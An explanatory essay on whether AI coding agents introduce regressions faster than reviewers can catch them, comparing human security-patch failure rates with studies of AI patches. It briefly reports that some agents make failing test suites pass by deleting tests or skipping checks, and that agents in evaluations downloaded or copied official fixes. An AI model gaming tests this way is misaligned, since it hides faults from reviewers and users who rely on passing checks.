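# Do automated AI patches introduce regressions faster than humans can review them?

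## What a regression is and what the question asks

In software engineering, a regression is a fault that a change introduces into something that worked before. The change is often a repair, as when a programmer edits a few lines to fix a bug and breaks a feature that depended on those lines. Programmers call such a set of changes a patch. It has long been folklore among them that patches for bugs and vulnerabilities (flaws that an attacker can exploit) often contain bugs of their own.

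The usual safeguard is code review, in which a second programmer reads a patch before the project accepts it. According to the essay *Agentic Code Review* (2026), review kept up with writing largely by luck, since a senior engineer could read code faster than a junior one could write it. This is no longer true with AI agents, which are language models that read, edit and run code over many steps with little or no human help. An agent can write a thousand lines in the time a person takes to read a paragraph.

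Agents now write a large part of the world's new code. On GitHub, the biggest site for hosting software projects, programmers use pull requests to submit changes for review and merging. EconoTimes' *More Than 40% of September GitHub Pull Requests* (2026) says, based on GitHub's annual figures, that more than 40% of pull requests in September 2026 began with an agent's draft, up from 17% in March. Those drafts accounted for 110 million pull requests that month, about six times the number in March. The share is higher at some AI companies. Anthropic, which makes the Claude models, reported in *When AI builds itself* that as of May 2026 Claude wrote more than 80% of the code the company merged.

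The 110 million includes new features and documentation as well as fixes, and it measures activity, not quality. It is also a minimum, because GitHub can count only the agents it detects. Such undercounts can be large. For *Detecting AI Coding Agents in Open Source*, Khosravani and Mockus (2026) searched more than 180 million repositories (a repository holds a project's code and its change history) and found 850,157 commits, or recorded changes, with some mark of Anthropic's agent Claude Code. Searching for the agent's account name, the signal most adoption studies use, finds 3.3% of them. They also found that agents visible through pull requests appear mostly to build features, while agents visible only in commits appear mostly to do maintenance, so pull-request counts may miss much of the bug fixing.

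### One small fix, from report to release

An imaginary invoicing program has a function that turns typed text into an amount of money. A shop in France types "12,50" for twelve and a half euros, and the function correctly reads the comma as a decimal mark. Then a shop in Ohio types "1,250", and the program sends an invoice for $1.25. The owner files a bug report.

A developer or an AI agent reproduces the error, traces it to the function and edits the code. The edit is now a candidate patch, which is a patch as generated, before any review or decision to merge. Its author opens a pull request, which shows the old and new lines with a short explanation. The project's servers run the test suite, a collection of small programs that call the code with known inputs and compare the results with the expected ones. A reviewer reads the change and may approve it, ask for corrections or reject it.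 If the patch passes the tests and review, a maintainer (someone with authority over the project) merges it, accepting it into the main code. Users get it with the next release.

Suppose the patch deletes every comma before reading the number. "1,250" now gives 1250, as the shop in Ohio wanted. But "12,50" also gives 1250, so the French shop bills its customers a hundred times too much. French amounts were read correctly before the patch, so this is a regression.

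A more careful author might add a rule that a comma separates thousands only when exactly three digits follow it and end the number. The code then parses "1,250" and "12,50" correctly but still parses "1,250,000" as 1.25. This patch is an incomplete fix, meaning that it leaves part of the original fault in place. Nothing works worse than before, but someone who believes the bug is gone will stop looking for it, which is serious when the bug is a security hole.

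Some cases are less clear. Suppose an author handles every comma correctly but also tidies the function, so that an empty field, which used to count as zero, now produces an error message. Whether that second change is a regression depends on the users. If a bookkeeper leaves the field blank for free items, something that worked has stopped working. If nobody leaves it blank, the change is harmless and perhaps an improvement. Programmers often advise each other to keep refactoring (restructuring code without meaning to alter what it does) out of bug fixes, because mixing the two makes a patch long and hard to understand. Mixing them also makes unintended changes like this one more likely.

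When the French shop complains, the maintainers can revert the patch, which undoes the merged change and brings the old bug back, or they can write a follow-up fix, a later change that repairs the fault in the patch. Either way, the original patch counts as a bug-introducing commit, a recorded change to which someone traces a bug discovered later. Researchers automate this tracing, but imperfectly.

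The research literature does not classify these cases consistently. *Has the Bug Really Been Fixed?* (Gu, Barr and colleagues, 2010) uses "bad fix" both for a patch that fails to fix its bug and for one that creates a new bug, but it proposes a separate measure for each problem. Coverage is the extent to which a patch correctly handles the inputs that trigger the bug, and disruption is the extent to which it disturbs the program's intended behavior. The patch that fails on "1,250,000" has poor coverage, while the one that deletes every comma has good coverage but high disruption. A "bad fix" rate that counts both problems is an upper limit on the regression rate and may be well above it.

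### Why fixes are risky

Whoever writes a fix starts from a reported symptom, and the report may not mention other situations the fix will affect. The function being fixed may have dozens of callers (other parts of the program that use it), and the patch changes the result for all of them, including callers the author has never seen. Checking them can easily take longer than writing the fix.

Security fixes in the Linux kernel, the core of the operating system, have gone wrong in much the same way. *Characteristics, Root Causes, and Detection of Incomplete Security Bug Fixes* (2025) traces incomplete fixes to three common causes: developers mistook a crash's symptoms for its cause, overlooked similar modules, or introduced a semantic error, meaning code that runs but does the wrong thing.

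Unfamiliarity with the code seems to make this worse. *How Do Fixes Become Bugs?* (Yin, Yuan and colleagues, 2011) examined incorrect fixes in Linux, two other open-source operating systems and a commercial one. At least 14.8% to 24.4% of the fixes for bugs found after release were incorrect and affected users, according to the summary in *An Exploratory Study on Regression Vulnerabilities* (2022). Developers who had never touched the files in question made 27% of the incorrect fixes. That figure fits the explanation, but we can't tell how much of the risk is due to unfamiliarity without knowing how many of the correct fixes those developers made.

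GitHub's guide *Agent pull requests are everywhere. Here's how to review them* describes an AI agent as a contributor that lacks information about a team's past incidents and any constraints not recorded in the repository. But an agent can search an entire repository for callers in seconds, which a hurried developer may not bother to do. We therefore can't tell from first principles whether agents or people should cause more regressions per patch.

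A regression test checks that existing behaviour survives a change, but a test suite covers only what someone thought to test. If nobody wrote a test with "12,50" in it, the patch that deletes every comma passes the whole suite. The GitHub guide warns reviewers about code that compiles and passes every test but is still wrong, such as code with a missing permission check on a path that no test exercises. It also warns that some agents get a failing suite to pass by removing tests or skipping checks.

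The guide's remedy is to require a new test that fails on the old code. If the agent cannot write one, either the fix is incomplete or the agent has misunderstood the bug. This protects well against patches that don't fix the bug, but much less well against regressions. For example, a test that checks for "1,250" fails before the patch and passes afterwards, even though the patch breaks the French invoices.

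### Candidate patches and merged patches

Suppose an agent generates 100 candidate patches and 30 of them contain a regression. Tests and reviewers stop 24 of those 30 and let all 70 sound patches through. The project then merges 76 patches, six of which contain a regression. The agent's regression rate is 30% before review and about 8% after it.

The catch rate is the share of faulty patches that review or testing stops before merging, here 80%. The six faulty patches that were merged are escaped regressions.

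A fault rate measured before review therefore can't be compared directly with one measured after it. The operating-system figures from Yin and colleagues cover fixes that people had written and that vendors or projects had already accepted. Comparing them with the imaginary agent's 30% would mean comparing checked human work with unchecked machine work. A low fault rate among merged AI patches can mislead in the opposite direction, because it may reflect either sound patches or reviewers who spent much of their time rejecting bad ones.

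Rates measured after merging also include only the faults that somebody has noticed. *Who Finishes the Job?* (2026), for instance, examines the follow-up fixes that agents' pull requests need after merging, but a regression that nobody has found yet has no follow-up fix to count.

Studies also use different denominators, so their percentages aren't always directly comparable. Gu and colleagues found that bad fixes made up as much as 9% of all bugs in three open-source projects, whereas Yin and colleagues reported what share of the fixes they considered were incorrect.

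GitHub's headline numbers need the same care. Agents opened 110 million pull requests in September, but many of those may never have been merged into any project's main code. Over the year to the end of that month, the site's users merged an average of 3.5 million pull requests a day, or a little over 100 million a month, including those from both people and agents. Agents alone opened about as many in September as users merged in an average month.

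### What "faster than humans can review" can mean

The phrase covers three questions, and a project can answer yes to one of them and no to the others.

The question can mean whether patches arrive faster than reviewers can read them. This compares the number of patches with review capacity, which is how many changes the available reviewers can examine carefully in a given time. The GitHub guide points out that one developer can start a dozen agent sessions in a morning, but people read no faster than before. At Anthropic, Claude shipped more than 800 fixes for one class of errors in April 2026, work that the supervising engineer thought would have taken a person four years. Reading all of them within the month would have meant reading about 36 every working day. Rojas (2026) noted in *GitHub's own data shows coding agents opened 110 million pull requests* that agents' pull requests also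 tend to be broader, with 87% changing several files, compared with 79% of other pull requests.

Some measurements suggest that reviewers are already falling behind. *Agentic Code Review* cites data from the analytics company Faros AI on 22,000 developers. As their teams went from low to high use of AI, the median duration of a review rose by 441.5%, and merges without any review rose by 31.3%. The essay cautions that Faros sells products in this market. A review backlog harms users only when reviewers clear it by reading less carefully or not at all, which lowers the catch rate.

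Whether more regressions escape per month than before depends on the number of patches, the share of them that are faulty, and the catch rate. If the number of patches rises sixfold and nothing else changes, escaped regressions also rise sixfold, even though no single patch is any worse. If a project's tests and reviewers used to miss 30% of faulty patches, they would now have to miss only 5% to keep the monthly number of escapes level, unless a smaller share of patches were faulty.

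That demands a lot of people, but agents can review code too, and more than one in five code reviews on GitHub now involve one. When Anthropic examined the bugs behind past incidents on its claude.ai service, it found that an automated Claude review of every change would have caught roughly a third of them before release. The company's own engineers had missed all of those bugs. Automated review can therefore raise the catch rate without more human reading, though it would still have missed about two thirds of the bugs in this case.

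Whether regressions escape review faster than people find them depends on the time to discovery, which is the interval between the merge and somebody noticing the fault. If 100 regressions escape each month and users and developers find 80, the number of hidden faults grows by 20 a month, even if the review queue is empty.

A long time to discovery also distorts other evidence. Recently merged code, which includes most AI-written code, looks cleaner than it is because its regressions have had less time to surface. Bodkin, Sokhansanj and Hadfield (2026), in *Comprehension Audits to Mitigate Risks from Automated AI Research*, discuss a proposal by Chan and colleagues that AI developers track their defect rate and time to discovery, broken down by severity. Both groups acknowledge that such measures lag, worsening only after the faulty patches have been in the code for a while.

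## How often human security patches failed: the 2017 study of 682 projects

A fault rate for AI patches is hard to interpret without a human rate for comparison. Li and Paxson (2017) estimated a human rate for security fixes in *A Large-Scale Empirical Study of Security Patches*, from 4,080 fixes for 3,094 vulnerabilities in 682 open-source projects. The projects ranged from a web add-on with four source files to the Linux kernel. The vulnerabilities became public between 2005 and 2016, before AI agents existed, so people wrote the patches.

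Li and Paxson started from the National Vulnerability Database, the US government's catalogue of publicly known vulnerabilities. Each entry has a CVE (Common Vulnerabilities and Exposures) number, and many link to the commit that fixed the flaw. They followed those links and downloaded each project's full change history. They also read 100 of the linked commits and found that all were real fixes.

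### Finding the fixes that needed fixing

Testing thousands of old patches would have been impractical, so Li and Paxson looked for vulnerabilities that developers had come back to. The database listed more than one commit for 11.5% of the vulnerabilities it covered. But its analysts seldom update an entry after publishing it, so repairs made months later are often missing.

To find the missing repairs, Li and Paxson searched each project's history for other commits whose message mentioned the CVE number or the hash that identifies the original fix. They excluded exact copies of a change and commits that only joined two lines of development. This left 682 vulnerabilities with repeat commits, or 22.0% of the total. The number of projects in the study was also 682, by coincidence.

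Developers often split a fix into several commits, so a repeat commit doesn't prove that the first one was faulty. Li and Paxson set aside 242 of these vulnerabilities as harmless because all their commits landed within 24 hours. Some of those first commits probably did contain mistakes that the developer soon noticed, but the mistakes had little time to reach users. The remaining 440 vulnerabilities made up 14.2% of all those in the study.

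They drew 50 of the 440 at random and read the commits. In 26 cases the first patch was incomplete. In 17 it was regressive, meaning it introduced an error that a later commit had to repair. Four cases were both. In the other 11, the later commits only tidied the code or added things like documentation or tests.

### From 50 cases to an overall rate

Of the 50 vulnerabilities, 17 (34%) had a regressive patch and 26 (52%) had an incomplete one. If the same shares hold for all 440, about 150 would have a regressive patch and about 229 an incomplete one, or 4.8% and 7.4% of the total of 3,094. Li and Paxson round these to 5% and 7% of all security fixes.

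Thirty-nine of the 50 first patches had at least one of the two faults, which works out at 11% of security fixes. *Characteristics, Root Causes, and Detection of Incomplete Security Bug Fixes*, the study of the Linux kernel, cites Li and Paxson for a figure of 12%, which is the sum of the two rates and counts the four patches that had both faults twice.

A different sample of 50 would have given somewhat different numbers. The ranges below come from applying a standard formula (the Wilson interval) to the sample counts and multiplying the results by 14.2%. They are not Li and Paxson's own figures.

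| Fault in the first patch | Cases in the sample of 50 | Estimated share of all vulnerabilities | 95% range | Median time to repair |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Incomplete | 26 | 7.4% | 5.5% to 9.3% | 181.5 days |
| Regressive | 17 | 4.8% | 3.2% to 6.8% | 33 days |
| Either or both | 39 | 11.1% | 9.2% to 12.4% | not given |

The regression rate for human patches could be 3% or nearly 7%, so a study that found a rate of 6% for AI patches would not show that AI does worse than people. The Linux kernel accounts for more than 900 of the vulnerabilities in the study, but the 50 sampled cases came from 42 repositories, so the sample doesn't depend on a single project.

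The ranges account only for sampling error. Li and Paxson think their figures are too low for other reasons. Their search could find a repair only if the commit message included the CVE number or the hash, and many developers include neither. There was also little time for problems with patches from 2016 to appear before the data ended.

Some faults stay hidden until somebody looks for them. *Mitigating Security Risks in Linux with KLAUS* (2023) describes a patch-checking tool that its developers used to find 30 incorrect patches, which they reported to the Linux community. Some of these patches could have let an attacker gain extra privileges on Android and Ubuntu systems.

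A recent dataset supports the first step of the calculation. *Beyond a Single Commit* (2026) used an automated tool to collect the patches for 3,269 vulnerabilities in 30 large projects. Of these patches, 756, or 23%, consisted of several commits. That is close to Li and Paxson's 22.0%, but we can't tell from it how many of the first commits were faulty.

### Small patches that stayed broken for months

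The median regressive patch in the sample was repaired after about a month, and the median incomplete patch after half a year. In both groups the median number of extra commits was one, so the delay probably came from noticing the problem rather than from solving it. People complain when a regression disrupts something they use, but an incomplete fix appears to work until somebody attacks it. These medians are based on only 17 and 26 cases, and the 24-hour filter excluded the quickest repairs.

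Most of the security patches were small, so they were not hard to read. The median security patch changed 7 lines of code, compared with 16 for other bug fixes in the same projects. Only 6% of security patches changed more than 100 lines, compared with about 20% of other fixes, and 70% changed a single file, compared with 55%.

*Why Not Fix It Once and for All?* (Qi, Li and Wang, 2026), a study of vulnerabilities that took several patches to fix, includes two Linux cases that show how a patch of a few lines can fail. In the first, a filesystem read a count from the disk and used it without checking its size. The patch rejected any count above a maximum. But the program stored the count as a signed integer, so a large enough value became negative and passed the check. Eighteen days later, a second patch changed the type from "int" to "unsigned int".

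The other patch was supposed to stop network devices with illegal names from crashing the kernel. It called an existing function to check the name. Any result of zero or above meant that the name was valid, but the developer assumed that only zero did. The patched kernel therefore refused most valid names, which was a serious new fault. The repair changed the condition "if (err)" to "if (err < 0)".

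In both cases the new lines look correct on their own. The mistake is in how they fit with code that the patch didn't change, so a reviewer who reads only the changed lines is likely to approve the patch.

The three root causes in the kernel study, which covers 26 failed security fixes, fit this pattern. In some cases the developer had treated a symptom. One patch dealt with a crash by removing an assertion (a check that stops the program when something that should be impossible happens). The kernel could then release the same piece of memory twice. In other cases the developer understood the flaw but missed another place where it occurred. One fix covered several filesystems but left out tmpfs.

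The remaining cases were semantic errors. In one, a developer meant to clear two neighbouring fields in memory but misspelled a name and cleared the same field twice, so the other could leak data. Nobody noticed the mistake for 1,564 days, although most of the 26 failures were found within 50 to 200 days.

A complete fix can also become incomplete later. In 2017 kernel developers fixed a memory flaw for a dozen types of processor. The next year other developers added support for a new type by reusing existing code but didn't carry over the fix, which brought the flaw back. The kernel study found this case by running a pattern-matching tool over the fixes for 1,615 kernel vulnerabilities. The study's 26 cases can't give a failure rate because they were collected by searching databases for fixes already described as incomplete or incorrect.

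### Why studies of ordinary bugs give other rates

Li and Paxson compare their results with two older studies of bug fixes in general, though the three studies counted different things. They report that one of the older studies found 9% of fixes faulty and the other found 15% to 25%.

Gu and colleagues studied reopened bugs. Developers reopen a report in the project's bug tracker when a symptom returns or a fix fails a regression test. Reopened reports made up between 4% and 7.25% of all bugs in the Java projects Ant, AspectJ and Rhino. After reading the comments on these reports, Gu and colleagues attributed 66% to 80% of them to a bad fix. Multiplying the two figures for each project shows that roughly 3% to 5% of all bugs were reopened because of a bad fix.

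The well-known 9% is higher because it covers the whole Apache bug database, although the paper's abstract presents it as a figure for those three projects. Among the database's 31,201 bugs, Gu and colleagues counted 1,977 bad fixes and another 830 duplicate reports of them. Without the duplicates, the share is 6.3%. That is a share of all reported bugs, including any that nobody had tried to fix, so the share of fixes that went wrong must have been at least as high. Gu and colleagues say their method undercounts bad fixes, but not by how much.

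One bug in Rhino, a JavaScript interpreter, needed three fixes in three months. The developer wanted to let scripts name a fallback for calls to functions that don't exist. The first patch was incomplete because it skipped one kind of call, under a comment that began "no idea what to do". The second handled every kind of call but introduced a regression, so it failed the regression tests. The third and final patch worked and was less than 100 lines long.

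The rate of 14.8% to 24.4% that Yin and colleagues found for operating systems covers only fixes for bugs that testing missed before release, which are likely to be harder than average. The rate also depends heavily on the type of bug. For concurrency bugs, which appear only when simultaneous operations interleave in certain orders, 39% of the fixes were incorrect. Yin and colleagues add that the reviewers of incorrect fixes, like the people who wrote them, usually didn't know enough about the code involved.

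Closer record-keeping turns up more faults. Firefox's developers link each change to the bugs it later caused, and according to *RippleGUItester* (2026), 12.2% of all changes to the browser introduced at least one new bug despite tests and code review. That rate covers new features and refactoring as well as fixes, but it is more than twice Li and Paxson's 5%. Li and Paxson leave open whether security fixes are more or less risky than others, because their count is an underestimate.

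### Newer counts of failed security patches

*A large-scale analysis of the effectiveness of publicly reported security patches* (Woo, Choi and Lee, 2025) covered 8,100 patches from the same database by using a program to find candidates for checking by hand. The program flagged a patch if a later commit changed the same spot in the same function by deleting a line the patch had added or restoring one it had deleted. After the manual check, Woo and colleagues found that 476 patches (5.9%) needed a supplement.

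This figure could be too low or too high. It could be too low because the rule misses many failures. When Woo and colleagues examined 236 patches already publicly described as incomplete, only 72% of the repairs had revisited the same lines. They also left those known failures out of the 476. It could be too high because only 239 of the 476 patches (3.0% of the total) had a later commit whose message suggested a security reason. Most of the other supplements restructured or tidied the code, or repaired patches that had stopped the program from compiling. The Linux kernel, rdesktop and ImageMagick account for 332 of the 476, so the habits of a few teams strongly affect the result.

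In 128 cases, the later commit completely undid the patch. For example, developers of the database program Redis fixed an integer overflow, a flaw in which a number grows too large for the space set aside for it, but the fix caused a memory leak. They reverted the patch and wrote another that solved both problems.

The median gap between a patch and its supplement was 64 days, and the average was 168. That median lies between Li and Paxson's two medians. Small patches were no more reliable than large ones, since the median unreliable patch added 11 lines and the median reliable patch added 13.

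People who copy open-source code into their products may never learn that a fix has failed, because public vulnerability databases didn't mention the supplementary patch in 84.6% of the cases. Woo and colleagues then searched 2,000 popular C and C++ projects and found incompletely patched functions in 95 of them.

Qi and colleagues report much lower rates. Of 25,113 vulnerabilities recorded up to May 2025, 1,646 had more than one patch. The researchers examined all 1,646 and classified 641 (2.6% of all the vulnerabilities) as involving an incomplete fix and 119 (0.5%) as involving a fix that introduced a bug. The most common reason for a second patch was harmless, as 830 vulnerabilities needed separate patches for different versions of a program or for different projects.

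The two studies counted differently, so the gap between their results doesn't mean that developers have become ten times better at avoiding regressions since 2016. Qi and colleagues counted only patches listed in the database, whereas Li and Paxson also searched the projects' histories, which nearly doubled the number of vulnerabilities with repeat commits. The repairs missing from the database are probably the late ones. Of the 518 incomplete fixes for which Qi and colleagues give a time, 336 had their last patch within a day. Li and Paxson's filter would have removed many such cases before counting. For regressions that last long enough to matter to users, 5% is therefore the better estimate, though it is probably still too low.

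### What the human rates can be compared with

Because these rates all describe patches after review, a fair comparison would use AI-written security patches that projects have merged, and would search later commits in the same way.

If the median regressive patch takes 33 days to repair, a study that follows each change for 30 days will miss more than half of such cases, and it will miss most incomplete fixes. This is one reason why *Who Finishes the Job?* reports a verified follow-up fix for only 2.34% of the 4,063 merged pull requests of all kinds in its human comparison group.

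Comparing the human failure rates with results from a laboratory test of candidate AI patches would make AI look worse than it is, partly because the human patches had passed review. A laboratory test can also run an attack against every patch on the day an agent writes it, and so catch incomplete fixes that would have gone unnoticed for half a year in a real project.

The rate of unreliable patches also depends on the type of bug. Woo and colleagues found that more than 90% of the unreliable patches were in C and C++ projects, mostly for flaws in how programs handle memory. For cross-site scripting, in which an attacker plants a script in someone else's web page, 5 of 1,034 patches (about 0.5%) were unreliable, compared with 5.9% overall. If a team gives its agents the web bugs and its senior developers the memory bugs, it could easily conclude that the agents are more reliable when the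 difference may come from the bugs.

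## A controlled test: 6,480 AI patches for six recent vulnerabilities

The human failure rates above come from patches that had already passed review. In *Frontier Models' Vulnerability Patches are Often F.L.A.W.E.D*, Mierczuk, Michaels and Hoodlet, who work at a password-manager company, looked at AI patches before any review. They had two AI agents write 6,480 candidate patches for six vulnerabilities that already had official fixes. About a quarter of the patches fixed the vulnerability without breaking anything else.

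The paper came out in August 2026 and drew heavy criticism, some of it deserved. 1Password's own summary of the work, *How information quality impacts LLMs' ability to patch complex, novel vulnerabilities* (2026), includes an October update that responds to some of the critics.

### Six vulnerabilities, 1,080 attempts at each

The agents were Anthropic's Claude Code, running the model Claude Opus 4.8, and OpenAI's Codex, running GPT-5.5. A model may simply reproduce an old bug's fix from its training data, so Mierczuk and colleagues chose vulnerabilities that became public between March 26 and May 12, 2026, probably too late to be included. To get hard cases, they also required the official fix to touch several files, functions or code paths.

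The six vulnerabilities, all serious, were in the Linux kernel, Google Chrome, the mail server Exim, the messaging software Apache ActiveMQ, Google's coding agent Gemini CLI, and Spring AI, a toolkit for building AI features into Java programs. The kernel flaw, nicknamed Copy Fail, lets someone with an ordinary account gain higher privileges. The flaws in Exim and Spring AI let a stranger run code on someone else's server.

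Each agent worked under three conditions: a single attempt at the patch, repeated attempts checked by a validator, and free exploration of the code. Under each condition, the researchers used nine prompt templates that imitated developers with different writing styles. Some templates described the bug incompletely or incorrectly. With 20 runs for each of the 27 combinations, each agent wrote 540 patches per vulnerability.

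The official fixes were public, so an agent could try to look them up. The researchers automatically checked each attempt's transcript for signs of this and excluded the 400 attempts that were flagged (about 6%), leaving 6,080 patches.

The same two models then graded the patches. Each model graded its own patches in a fresh session and also graded the other model's patches. The published results average the two sets of grades.

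### Half the patches left the hole open

The graders sorted the patches into five classes, and 1Password reports that 53.9% fell into the worst three. Davi Ottenheimer's hostile blog post, *Disinformation Pushed by 1Password* (flyingpenguin, 2026), quotes the paper's figure of 4.5% for patches that added a new vulnerability. Subtracting that from 53.9% leaves about 49% that failed to fix the old vulnerability and added no new one.

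| Outcome | Old vulnerability | Other effects | Share of 6,080 patches |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Clean fix | Fixed | None | 26.0% |
| Fix with side effects | Fixed | Wrongly changes other behaviour | 20.1% |
| No fix | Still there | No new vulnerability | about 49.4% |
| Fix that adds a hole | Fixed | New vulnerability | 4.5% together with the next row |
| No fix, and adds a hole | Still there | New vulnerability | see the row above |

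The fixes with side effects caused regressions, as deleting every comma did in the invoicing program. Some rejected valid input along with malicious input. Others subtly changed how the program read expressions, or replaced an allowlist (which permits only what is on it) with a denylist (which permits everything not on it).

About 25% of these candidate patches caused regressions, counting both new vulnerabilities and side effects. The true rate may be higher, because the classes don't record whether a patch that failed to fix the bug also broke something. Incomplete fixes were about twice as common as regressions. The researchers had expected much better results, with more than 67% of patches clean.

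1Password says that the share of clean fixes varied considerably among the six vulnerabilities, so the average of 26% is a weak guide to any particular bug. More than 6,000 attempts give a good measurement of how these agents did on these six bugs, but six bugs are a small sample. If the researchers had replaced a bug that the agents never fixed cleanly with one that they always fixed cleanly, the average would have risen by about 17 points.

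The accuracy of the prompt also made a big difference. When all the information was correct and carefully vetted, 31% of the patches were clean, compared with 15% when the prompt was wrong about the cause of the bug or the direction of the fix. flyingpenguin quotes 65.0% and 15.2% from the paper. The two figures for correct guidance are so far apart that they must describe different sets of runs or different definitions of a fix. In both pairs, wrong guidance cut the success rate by at least half. This matters in practice because whoever reports a bug may only be guessing at its cause.

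### How a patch can stop the attack and keep the flaw

Spring AI passed users' text to an evaluator, the part of a program that interprets and runs expressions. This evaluator could run an attacker's code. Both agents often escaped selected characters in the text, marking them so that the evaluator would treat them as plain text. The correct fix was to replace the evaluator with a restricted one.

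In a simplified example, a program searches for a book by building and evaluating the expression `title == 'X'`, where X is whatever the user typed. An attacker types a quotation mark, which ends the title early, and then a command, which the program runs. A patch that puts a backslash before every quotation mark stops this attack, because the attacker's quotation mark no longer ends the title.

Now the attacker types a backslash followed by a quotation mark. The patch inserts its own backslash between them. The evaluator reads the two backslashes as one ordinary backslash, so the quotation mark ends the title again and the command runs. A programmer could escape backslashes too, but the program may accept text without quotation marks somewhere else. A restricted evaluator can't run a command even if it gets past the escaping.

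A test based on the original attack would fail on the old code and pass on the escaping patch, so requiring such a test, as GitHub advises, would not catch this fault. To find it, the reviewer would have to know about the evaluator and ask whether any other input could reach it.

1Password found this sort of fragility in more than a third of the patches that the graders had accepted as fixing the vulnerability, with or without side effects. If the same proportion applies to the clean fixes alone, at most about 17% of all the patches were clean and also removed the underlying flaw. Not every fragile patch can be bypassed, and some may hold for as long as the program is in use.

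### The grading missed many faults

The grading is the weakest part of the study. According to flyingpenguin, which draws on the paper's later pages, the automated grades matched the researchers' judgment only 65.9% of the time.

The graders missed most instances of one error in the Copy Fail patches. The kernel maintainers' first fix contained an off-by-one error, a common mistake in which code counts one item too many or too few. The maintainers corrected it one commit later, but the graders' answer key included only the first fix. The researchers compared the AI patches with the corrected version and found the same error in 248 of 783, of which the graders had caught 24. If the other 224 counted as new vulnerabilities, the share of all patches that added one would rise from 4.5% to about 8%.

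The Chrome vulnerability was a use-after-free, a bug in which a program keeps using memory after freeing it. Roughly 40% of the patches with the right overall design only moved the bug into a callback, a function that runs later. The graders passed many of these patches as clean.

Both mistakes inflated the agents' published figures for these two bugs. Any grading errors on the other four could go in either direction.

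flyingpenguin also objects that the study has no human baseline. The paper does discuss the first human fix for two bugs, Copy Fail and one in the web server freenginx, and both fixes were faulty. Two cases can't provide a failure rate. But the kernel's maintainers know that code as well as anyone, and they made the same mistake as about a third of the AI patches.

### Were the conditions fair to the agents?

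The security company Trail of Bits (2026) called the 26% figure misleading because it includes runs in which the agent was prompted to apply the wrong fix or could not compile or test its patch.

By 1Password's figures, leaving out the wrong instructions doesn't help the agents much, since their success rate with correct guidance is still only 31%. It helps a great deal if the 65% that flyingpenguin quotes is the right comparison. The ban on testing may also have lowered the success rate. *AI vulnerability patching has a grading problem* (Pogorelec, 2026) describes a separate experiment at Northwestern University in which telling agents how to build and test the code raised their success rate on C and C++ bugs by 20 percentage points. People who write patches usually test them, so a result from agents that can't is mainly useful as a warning against using agents without letting them test.

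Trail of Bits also recounted the patches, and 2,634 of 3,067 (86%) blocked the exploit that came with the task, according to *Finding and Fixing Vulnerabilities Using AI* (Wheeler, 2026), a guide from the Open Source Security Foundation. Both Wheeler and Trail of Bits say that this is far too generous as a success rate. An escaping patch for Spring AI would count as a success as long as it stopped the one attack in the test.

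The agents also ran at their default effort settings, medium for GPT-5.5 and high for Opus 4.8, rather than at the maximum. More effort would probably have produced better patches, but we can't tell from the study how much better. 1Password replies that it wanted to imitate the constraints developers plausibly work under, such as default settings, cost limits and bad information. It now accepts that these constraints may have limited what the agents could do.

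The 26% success rate doesn't apply to security bugs in general, because the paper chose difficult ones. The paper discloses this, but Wheeler points out that news reports often left it out. Many vulnerabilities need a change to only one line or a few neighbouring lines, and Wheeler thinks AI is especially good at those once someone has told it what to fix. Most of the human security patches that Li and Paxson collected were also small.

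Neither 1Password nor the paper's critics are disinterested. 1Password is a security vendor, and the paper was its new research team's first project. Trail of Bits works with OpenAI on Patch the Planet, a project to fix open-source software, and the paper criticises two of that project's patches. Hussain (2026), who used to work at Trail of Bits, complains in *FLAWED's Flaws and What This Means for Industry Research* of arithmetic errors, neglect of earlier research, and the use of "peer review" for comments from three people in the industry. These are fair criticisms of the paper's scholarship, but we can't tell from them what the success rate should have been.

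The researchers' motives matter less because anyone who distrusts their grades can grade the patches again. 1Password released all 6,480 patches, including the excluded ones, and the software that tested them.

In its response to 1Password, Anthropic said that AI now produces patches faster than anyone can verify them. It recommended verifying patches by running the code instead of inspecting it, and keeping experts as the final reviewers at AI's current level of ability. The Copy Fail results support this advice, since two strong models with an answer key missed more than nine in ten of the off-by-one errors. However, running the code helps only if the tests are the right ones. The original attack is an obvious test for the Spring AI patches, but the patches that relied on escaping often passed it.

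### Larger tests with different checks

The Northwestern researchers had agents patch 112 real bugs from 84 projects in C, C++, Go and Rust. They then ran the tests that each project's maintainers had written for the real fix on the AI patches. Pogorelec reports that patches from Claude Opus 4.7, the newest model they used, stopped the crash about 90% of the time but passed the maintainers' tests only about 61% of the time.

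One bug in the programming language PHP shows where the difference comes from. One patch corrected the faulty logic as the maintainers had. Another made PHP return an error whenever the input looked unusual, which stopped the crash but broke calls that PHP is supposed to handle. Both patches passed PHP's existing tests. Only the maintainers' new test distinguished them, and a project fixing a bug for the first time doesn't have such a test yet.

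Strict tests can also fail good patches. In one case, an agent wrote a correct fix but added a test that conflicted with the maintainers' test file, so the patch counted as a failure. The 61% figure could therefore be slightly low.

It could also have been far too high if the researchers hadn't watched for agents finding existing fixes. With web search on, one agent downloaded the official fix within its first four actions. Another, given the project's full history, found an earlier related fix and copied it almost line for line. A human developer would sensibly do the same, but copying makes the result a poor measure of how well an agent handles a bug nobody has fixed.

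*PatchBench* (2026) alters the code and transplants vulnerabilities into new places to keep agents from relying on remembered fixes. It has 213 tasks from 32 C and C++ projects. A patched program must withstand inputs that would crash the unpatched program and still handle harmless inputs correctly, so the checks cover both incomplete fixes and regressions. Wheeler reports that the best agent solved 59% of the tasks and that every agent failed the same 67.

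Meta (2025) took a similar approach in AutoPatchBench, a set of C and C++ bugs with verified fixes. The benchmark tests patches by fuzzing, which feeds a program many automatically generated inputs, and by differential testing, which compares the behaviour of different versions of a program.

*Why LLMs Fail* (Al-Maamari, 2026) checked 319 AI patches for 64 Java vulnerabilities by compiling them, testing them against the attack and running the project's test suite. Only 24.8% passed everything, and 51.4% failed on both security and function. The 24.8% pass rate is close to 1Password's 26.0%, probably by coincidence, since the bugs and checks were different.

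The best evidence of progress comes from the AI Cyber Challenge, a contest run by DARPA, the US defence research agency, to encourage automatic bug finding and repair. Team Atlanta's *Patching Vulnerabilities with Coding Agents in 2026* (2026) compares agents from different years on the same 63 vulnerabilities. Claude Code with Claude 3.7 Sonnet, the 2025 baseline, correctly patched 33, and by early 2026 the best agents correctly patched about 45. The team counts a patch as correct only if it stops the crash and the program still behaves as intended.

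| Test | Bugs | What a patch had to pass | Correct patches |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 1Password | 6, chosen for complexity | Grading by two AI models | 26.0% |
| Northwestern, from Pogorelec | 112 in C, C++, Go and Rust | The maintainers' tests for the fix | about 61% (newest model) |
| *PatchBench* | 213 in C and C++ | Crashing and harmless inputs | 59% (best agent) |
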